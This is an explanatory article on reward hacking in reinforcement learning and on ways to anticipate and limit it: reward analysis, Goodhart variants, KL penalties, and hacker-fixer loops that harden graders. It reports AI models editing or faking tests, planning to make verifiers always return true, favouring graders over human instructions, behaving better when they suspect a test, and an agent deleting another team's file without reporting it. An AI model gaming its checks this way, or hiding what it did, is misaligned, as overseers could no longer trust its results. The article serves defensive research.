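# Anticipating reward exploits before training, and limiting them with KL penalties and trust regions

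## Proxy rewards and why training exploits them

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method first became widely known through programs that play games. Developers of large language models now use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text.

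The main problem with training a system to maximise a score is that the score is almost never exactly what the designer wanted. It is a proxy for the designer's goal, and where the two differ, the system can learn behaviour that earns the score without achieving the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### The training loop

What training changes is a policy: a probability distribution over actions or responses in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt together with whatever the model has read and written so far. One round of training goes like this:

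1. Sample. The policy produces a batch of responses, often several to the same prompt.
2. Score. A grader, meaning whatever computes the reward, gives each response a number.
3. Update. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more probable and the others less.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so a simple version of the algorithm weights the first response by +0.75 and each of the others by −0.25, making the first more likely and the others less likely. Repeating this over thousands of batches raises the expected reward, J(π) = E[r(x, y)], where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and r is the grader's score. Nothing in this formula measures whether a response does what the designer intended.

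### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is a score for what the designer wants, but usually nobody can compute it during training. It may take months to learn whether advice was good, and testing a program on every possible input would take too long. So training maximises a proxy reward, a score that can be computed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward while defeating the designer's intent, and reward hacking means learning or using one.

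The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and drove in a loop, hitting them repeatedly. An article from the Manhattan Institute recounts that the agent kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet still scored higher than "is possible by completing the course in the normal way".

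DeepMind (2020) traced the problem to the reward, which gave the agent points for hitting blocks along the track. Designers add these intermediate rewards, called shaping rewards, because an agent that earns nothing until the finish line has little to learn from. But shaping can change which policy is best. Circling was the better policy under this reward, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

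### Where a language model's reward comes from

A video game comes with a score. Text does not, and developers get one from two main sources.

One proxy is a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. Developers show people (or another AI) two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit the network so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice, commonly with the formula P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. The network can score far more responses than people could read, but it has learned from a finite set of comparisons and can reward any accidental pattern in them.

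In a recent and mostly comic case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality option, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors. According to Rogero, outputs that mentioned creatures then went into the training data for later models, which spread the habit.

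The other source is a program that checks answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a known one, and for a coding problem, it runs tests. Such a grader doesn't have to estimate human preferences, so it can't misjudge them, but it covers only what its author thought to check. For example, a task might ask for a function that returns the n-th prime number and test it only for n = 1, 10 and 100. A function that returns 2, 29 and 541 for those inputs, and nothing for any other, would pass every test.

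Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark around this weakness. The agent gets a folder holding a starter solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests, and it can view, edit and run all of them. It can therefore write the expected outputs into its program, have the program look them up in the test file, or edit the test script so that everything passes. The benchmark also holds back a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones deserves suspicion. (It may just have a bug, so the hidden tests are a better proxy and still a proxy.)

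Some developers also use a language model as a judge, with written instructions on what to look for. This helps with work that no simple program can check, but it introduces the judge's errors.

### The optimiser as an adversary

Any proxy score equals the true score plus an error. A procedure that selects attempts by proxy score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for error in the attempt's favour. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value the most. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and each round starts from a policy that previous rounds have already tilted towards whatever the grader overrates.

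Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the problem in 20, edits the tests to pass in 10, and fails in the other 970. The grader gives all 30 passes a reward of 1, so the update makes all 30 more likely, and a third of the reinforcement goes to test-editing. If the task were so hard that the policy found no honest solutions, all of the reinforcement would go to test-editing.

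It therefore makes sense to treat the optimiser as a security engineer would treat an adversary, and to assume that training will find any flaw within its reach. This doesn't require hostile intent. The boat agent, for example, had no concept of a race. The same view of test scores appears in guidance on AI evaluations from NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute. When a model passes a test through a loophole, the measurement is spoiled because the evaluator's intent was violated, whatever the model intended. The same reasoning applies to a training reward, which is also a measurement.

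The comparison with a human attacker fails in one respect, because an attacker can read the grader's code and work out an attack that no one has tried, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has produced. An exploit that never appears in the samples gets no reward, so training can't directly make it more likely.

This limit is weaker for language models than it was for the boat, because a model can reason its way to an exploit within a single attempt. Rogero reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote during training on coding tasks, in which they plan to make a verification function always return true. He also cites *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which found that 72% of the episodes with reward hacking contained an explicit written rationale for it, often one that framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

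There is some evidence that training pushes models further in this direction. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

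### How common exploits are now

The exploit rate is the fraction of a policy's attempts that use an exploit. The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

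| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two OpenAI figures and the two for Gemini 4 appear on Gray Swan's front page, and Faisal reports the others. The figures are so uncertain that the exact order near the top means little (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too big for this uncertainty to explain.

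A low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a different set of environments and got roughly 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, the two models that tie at 4.1% in the table. The post also describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls tentative, in one environment built to tempt the model. Adding a line that told the model the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a model also behaves better when it works out for itself that it is being tested, published rates will understate its rate elsewhere.

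How often a model exploits its reward depends about as much on the task as on the model. Thaman tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tools and found exploit rates as low as 0%, but models with a clean record on standard tasks could resume exploiting on harder variants. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Rogero cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. Studies disagree on whether more capable models reward hack more often. Of those Rogero compares, two found that they generally do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and another found the opposite.

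Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reward hacking. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model has to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Minh Hoang added a short definition of ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 attempts, and lost. Five attempts are few, but the result suggests that some of what a benchmark counts as cheating is a reasonable reading of loose instructions. Loose instructions can't explain all of it, though. In METR's tests of mid-2025, which Rogero reprints, a model reward hacked 80% of the time under the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

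### Two defences, and a way to measure distance

One defence is to fix the reward before training starts. Developers analyse the reward function or run automated attacks on it to find behaviours that the grader would overrate, then correct the flaws that allow them.

The other works on the policy. It leaves the reward's flaws where they are and limits how far training can move the policy from a reference policy, a fixed policy that is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. This takes a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

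KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π_ref is the average, over responses y sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of y's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose every attempt is either an exploit or honest, and that the reference policy exploits 1% of the time and the trained policy 50%.

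- Exploit: 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.01) = 1.956
- Honest attempt: 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.99) = −0.342
- Total: about 1.61 nats

The total would be zero if the two policies were identical. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in this example gives about 0.64 nats. It becomes very large when the trained policy often does something that the reference policy almost never does.

A KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. A trust region limits how far the policy may move, either in one update or from the reference policy overall. Neither requires anyone to know what the exploit is, so they can hold back exploits that search and repair didn't find in time, though they also hold back some of the improvement that the developers wanted. How much they hold back a given exploit depends on how likely it is under the reference policy. Raising an exploit's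 probability from 1% to 50% uses 1.61 nats of divergence, while raising it from 40% to 50% uses 0.02.

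## Listing exploits by analysing the reward function

A designer can find many exploits by reading the reward function. For example, a designer who had asked how a boat could score the most points by hitting targets and ignoring the finish line would probably have thought of driving in circles. This analysis needs no trained model and almost no computing, so it makes sense to do it first.

### A procedure on paper

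Suppose a developer plans to train a coding agent with the reward

r = T + 0.3q − 0.01k

where T is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, q is an AI judge's rating of the code's readability from 0 to 1, and k is the number of commands the agent runs. The developer can go through it like this:

1. Write down the intent as an outcome, without mentioning the reward. Here, the program should do what the user asked on any input, a colleague should be able to maintain it, and the agent shouldn't waste computing time.
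2. Take each term alone and describe the behaviour that would maximise it if nothing else counted. For T, that is editing the tests or memorising the expected outputs. For q, it is a tidy, well-commented program that needn't work. For the charge on commands, it is submitting at once without running anything.
3. Go through the channels by which a score can rise while the task stays undone: wrong weights, missing terms, measurements the agent can influence, the grader's code, a judge open to persuasion, bugs in the simulator, and the length of the episode (one complete attempt).
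4. Work out the full reward for every behaviour on the list, and compare it with the reward for an honest success, an honest failure and doing nothing.

Calculating the reward for example attempts can reveal problems that reading the formula doesn't. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds after 40 commands and gets a readability rating of 0.6. Its reward is 1 + 0.18 − 0.40 = 0.78. An agent that edits the tests after 3 commands and gets the same rating receives 1 + 0.18 − 0.03 = 1.15, so the penalty of 0.01 per command makes cheating more rewarding than passing honestly.

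Giving up can also earn more than an honest attempt. Submitting a neat program that doesn't work, without running a single command, earns 0.27 if the program is rated 0.9. An honest attempt earns p − 0.22 on average, where p is its chance of success, so this reward favours giving up on harder tasks, where p is below 0.49.

Considering each term alone matters most for terms that reward a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can change which policy is best. In its worked example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent away from the goal for a very long time. If the proxy also gives M/20 for being in an intermediate state, staying there yields a higher average reward, so the best policy under the proxy never goes on to the goal.

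### Prompts for the list

Several taxonomies can help a designer think of entries. For errors in the terms themselves, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three types, which they illustrate with traffic control:

- Misweighting: the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for the acceleration that burns fuel.
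- Ontological error: a different quantity stands in for the one that matters, such as average speed for average commuting time.
- Scope error: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speeds on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

They built nine flawed proxies of these types for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on each. The true reward fell as the proxy reward rose in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are some reason to check whether each term measures the right thing before fine-tuning its weight. Wrong weights can still do harm, as with a misweighted Riverraid proxy that didn't reduce the true reward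 as the models grew but did when training ran longer.

A reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. In the pandemic task, one proxy reward included health and the economy but not political cost. The larger model learned to impose restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, which scored well on both health and the economy but would have been hard to defend to voters.

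Measurements and machinery are the subject of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more of them. If its designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, it can pour bleach down the drain. The paper traces such behaviour to six general causes:

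- The agent can observe the goal only partly.
- The system is so complicated that it probably contains a usable bug.
- The reward refers to an abstract concept, which a learned model has to score and may score wildly wrongly on some inputs.
- The reward relies on a correlation that breaks when something optimises it hard.
- The score feeds on itself, as when a website shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
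- Some physical device computes the reward, and the agent may be able to reach it.

Language-model judges fall under the third cause. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that a fixed GPT-4 judge would rate highly. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Changing only the format, such as by turning paragraphs into bullet points or adding headers, raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing the content lowered them by 0.08. The models had also learned to write 40% more without adding information.

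GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may be less sensitive to format. But a developer can run the same test on any judge before training by changing the format of some responses, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the scores change. If they do, format belongs on the list of exploits.

Simulator bugs are harder to list, because the designer usually doesn't know about them. Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of the agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they survived for a very long time without shooting. A designer working on paper could hardly have predicted that specific bug, but could have noted that anything that stops the plane without ending the game would score well, and then tested for it.

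Finding exploits that depend on episode length takes some arithmetic. If an agent can trigger a checkpoint worth 1 point every 10 steps, circling for a whole 1,000-step episode earns 100 points. If finishing ends the episode with a bonus of 50, the agent does better by circling than by finishing straight away. When every step carries a penalty, the agent may instead do best by ending the episode quickly, even in failure. A penalty for losing can also make stalling the better choice. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives the example of an agent that paused Tetris so as never to lose.

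It also helps to read through known cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for exploits like these. Krakovna's master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, combines cases from several older collections. It covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, and it aims to include only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. A designer can check whether each trick on the list would work in their own system.

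### Four ways a good measure goes bad

Some proxies on the list look fine because they track the goal in ordinary conditions. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a relationship tends to collapse once people use the measure as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, each of which suggests a different question to ask about a proxy.

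Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting responses with high proxy scores also selects for noise that happened to raise those scores. If the proxy score is the true value plus noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected true value is half the score, so a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The designer therefore needs to estimate how noisy the score is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this kind of Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, because a designer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

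Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as the system gets stronger. The designer should ask what the highest-scoring input imaginable would look like, and whether anyone has checked the proxy on something like it.

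Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation increases something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies this to language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. To find such exploits, a designer can check whether forcing up each term in the reward function would improve the result.

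Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could. In 2026 models write out plans to defeat their graders, so this problem needs attention now.

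The amount of damage depends on how large the errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large errors are. Long tails favour the strong form. As a rough guide for the list, a term that can be wrong by a huge amount deserves attention before one whose error can only be small.

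### Tampering with the grader

This all assumes the reward function stays as the designer wrote it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when the agent can change it. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with its inputs, as when the cleaning robot covers its camera. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the parts a designer should check: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that runs it, and the machine register that holds the result.

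Everitt and colleagues find such openings with a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it maximises and a circle for anything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, though a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The simplest useful diagram has four shapes. The route the designer wants runs from the action square through a circle for the state of the world to the reward diamond. If the agent can alter its reward function, a second route runs from the action square through a circle for the reward function to the same diamond.

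An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from an action to the reward. If no such path exists and the diagram is right, the designer can cross that kind of tampering off the list, but finding a path shows only that the tampering might increase the reward.

In one example, an agent on a small grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. The agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it scores 2, while the intended reward is 0.

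For the coding agent above, one path runs from its commands through the program to the test result, and another runs through the test script, which the agents in *EvilGenie* could edit. The second path takes a minute to draw, and denying the agent write access to the script removes it.

### Sanity checks, and what they found in driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turns this sort of analysis into eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning. To apply the checks to published work, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 closely, mostly with help from those papers' authors.

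| Check | Question | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Preference order | Does a clearly worse trip get a lower score? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving stop paying? | 0 of 9 were stricter than the estimated rate of drunk 16–17-year-olds |
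| Learnable loophole | Does bad behaviour seen after training raise the score? | No blatant cases; one car kept to the centre of the track at the cost of speed |
| Missing attribute | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Redundant attribute | Do two terms count the same thing? | A crash penalty and a repair bill, for example |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved? | Yes for all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
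| Incomplete description | Does the paper state the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions? | 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

Most shaping terms are rules of thumb that sometimes favour the wrong action. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed this guarantee.

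The preference check compares two trips that everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. A reward function can easily rank them wrongly. For example, with a reward of 1 per kilometre and a crash penalty of 4, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car scores 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a metric of how well a reward function's rankings agree with a person's.

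The risk check finds flaws that remain when the order is right. Take three outcomes, where A is worse than B and B is worse than C. There is some probability p at which a rational agent would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

Suppose a car's total reward for a trip, G, is +10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. This passes the preference check. If c is the probability of a crash, the average reward for driving is 10(1 − c) − 50c = 10 − 60c, which is positive whenever c is below 1/6. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on 16% of its trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen at the halfway point, the two options score equally at one crash every 55 km. For staying parked to score higher whenever the car crashes more than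 once in 100,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 1,000,000.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards that allowed it. Even under the strictest of these, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds would have been acceptable. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less, but the errors are too large to depend on these details.

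The designers kept crash penalties small because an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a large penalty may teach it to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that developers should fix it through the training method. Developers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

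The same calculation works for cheating. Suppose the reward is 1 for a passed test, −x for a detected cheat and 0 for an honest failure. If the grader detects a cheat with probability d, cheating has a higher expected reward than honest failure when (1 − d) − dx is positive, or d is below 1/(1 + x). With a penalty of 1, the grader has to catch more than half of all cheats to make cheating worse than honest failure. If it catches only 10%, the penalty has to be above 9.

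Even a reasonable-looking measure of progress can fail this kind of comparison. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi, and so would most people. A coding reward equal to the share of tests passed has the same problem.

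### How people design rewards in practice

Designers seldom list exploits by analysing the reward function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, including 17 PhD students, to design a reward for a small game within an hour.

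The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with 10% probability at each step and can't eat while thirsty. Its goal is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice, 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry, would have worked with every available algorithm. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% chose a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

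One participant assigned rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, always hungry, even though the values seem to rank the four situations sensibly. Staying at the water earns a safe 0.3 per step, or 60 over the game, while going to the food risks a long thirsty walk back at −1 per step.

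In their comments while working, 83% of participants rated situations one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. It is also the best reason to work out totals on paper, since adding up the reward for standing still reveals the mistake.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm used in the trials. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled their ranking. Good behaviour in a trial may therefore show only that the algorithm hasn't found an exploit yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train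 for longer with the final reward than they did in the trials, which gives the algorithm more time to find one.

The study used one toy task and mostly students, so its percentages may not apply to professional teams. But real rewards usually have many more than four numbers to get wrong.

Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions as code, trains a policy on each, reviews the results and revises the best one. This is still trial and error, though faster, and it depends on the score used to choose the best function. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies got at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch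 a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Can a person foresee what a stronger optimiser will find?

The main objection to listing exploits on paper is that training is also a search for them, and may be much better at finding them than the designer. There is good evidence for this in one of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, where the proxy was average speed and the trained policy controlled cars joining a highway. Small models learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which kept the highway traffic moving fast. Average speed went up, but so did the average commute time, because the stopped cars never arrived. The change was sudden, as in four of the nine cases, so watching smaller models would have given little warning.

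People are also poor at guessing where a reward will fail. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks driving scenarios likely to expose flaws in a reward. The method did better than choosing scenarios by how difficult they looked, and some of the useful scenarios looked easy. In one, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that the problem will grow, because correct rewards become harder to specify as policies produce more complex outputs and get better at exploiting errors.

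New exploits fall into recurring classes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that bad reward functions have general causes and aren't just separate mistakes. For example, the agent in the boat race looped to collect a small repeated reward, and Pan and colleagues cite the same behaviour in three Atari games. They also cite an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning points. The ramp exploit is also less mysterious when the reward is written down, because anyone who asks how to maximise average speed alone will soon think of keeping the slow cars off the road.

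People can sometimes find the specific instance too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two policies written by hand to check that the humanoid tasks' rewards were at fault. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The researchers had already seen strange policies, which must have helped.

Hindsight weakens the reply more generally. Researchers built these taxonomies from known exploits, so known exploits should be expected to fit them, and a class as broad as "simulator bug" will fit almost anything. None of these studies ran the direct test of having designers list exploits before training and then counting how many of the exploits found during training were on the list.

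Calculation can help designers anticipate a few more exploits. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a policy and a proxy reward. They then compute the true reward under which the policy does worst, considering only rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the result is a set of weights that shows which features leave the policy most exposed. The correlation sets no limit on the true reward for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

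The list therefore seems reliable for identifying classes of exploit, but not individual exploits. For some classes that is enough, because a designer who removes the agent's access to the test script doesn't need to foresee every possible edit. For simulator bugs and persuadable judges, knowing the class only narrows the search, which developers increasingly leave to AI attackers. No list can be complete in any case, since *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proved that, if every policy is possible, only trivial proxies are unhackable.

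## Using AI attackers to find exploits before training

An AI attacker is a language model that a developer tells to earn full reward without doing the task. Unlike a designer who only lists possible exploits, it works in the real environment, so it can try an idea and see at once whether the grader accepts it. The developer can then fix the grader before any policy trains on it.

### How many graders accept a cheat

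In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks for AI agents from five public benchmarks, each with a program that checks the result. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to find ways to pass the check without solving the task, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. An AI judge sorted the results. The 395 tasks with at least one apparent exploit went through a more thorough second round, which confirmed exploits in 331 of them and produced 3,632 successful attacks.

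Most of the attacks were simple. About 62% passed the tests with a program that contained no real logic, and 29% made up the expected output (the categories overlap). Less often, attackers read the grader's code or answer key, or replaced system programs that the grader relied on. Many tasks also had several independent vulnerabilities. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Attackers passed by faking software packages, a running process, or the program that reports the resolutions, so fixing one of these vulnerabilities would have left the other two.

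Two papers by overlapping teams give different totals for this audit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reported that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were exploitable, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reported 409 of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0.

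The rise almost certainly comes from a change in how the teams counted tasks, and it isn't evidence that the benchmarks became easier to exploit. Stronger attackers can't explain it, because both papers describe the same three models and the same 3,632 successful attacks. A small part of the rise comes from the total number of tasks. The June total of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates because the benchmarks overlap, and without them the June rate would be 17%. The rest comes from the Terminal Bench family, where the number of exploitable tasks went from 85 to 171, while the number for SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, stayed at 238.

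### The hacker-fixer loop

Repairing hundreds of graders by hand would take a long time, and a repair can easily miss the next exploit or break the task. Zhong and colleagues automate the work with three agents, which they call the hacker, the fixer and the solver:

1. Precheck. The solver attempts the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never succeeds, the loop skips the task.
2. Attack. The hacker tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts, and the later ones start with a record of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
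3. Patch. The fixer reads the successful attack and the grader's code, then edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit. It can also decide that the attack was really an honest solution and change nothing.
4. Check. The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to ten rounds.

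Without the solver, the fixer could stop every exploit by rejecting every submission.

Zhong and colleagues also let the hacker read the grader's code, which a policy in training usually can't do. This makes up for the hacker being a fairly weak model. In KernelBench, for example, an agent has to write programs that run fast on graphics chips. The grader divides the running time of a reference program by that of the submission, so a hacker that had read the code raised its score by slowing down the reference program. The grader reported a speedup of almost 94,000 times. A stronger model that couldn't see the code never tried this in 49 attempts. Fixing the grader works just as well against an attacker that thinks of the exploit without reading the code.

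The other addition is a shared store of patches, which lets each fixer copy general repairs from the others. Tasks in one benchmark often use the same checking code, so without the store each fixer would have to write the same repair itself. The final grader for the first KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer had written.

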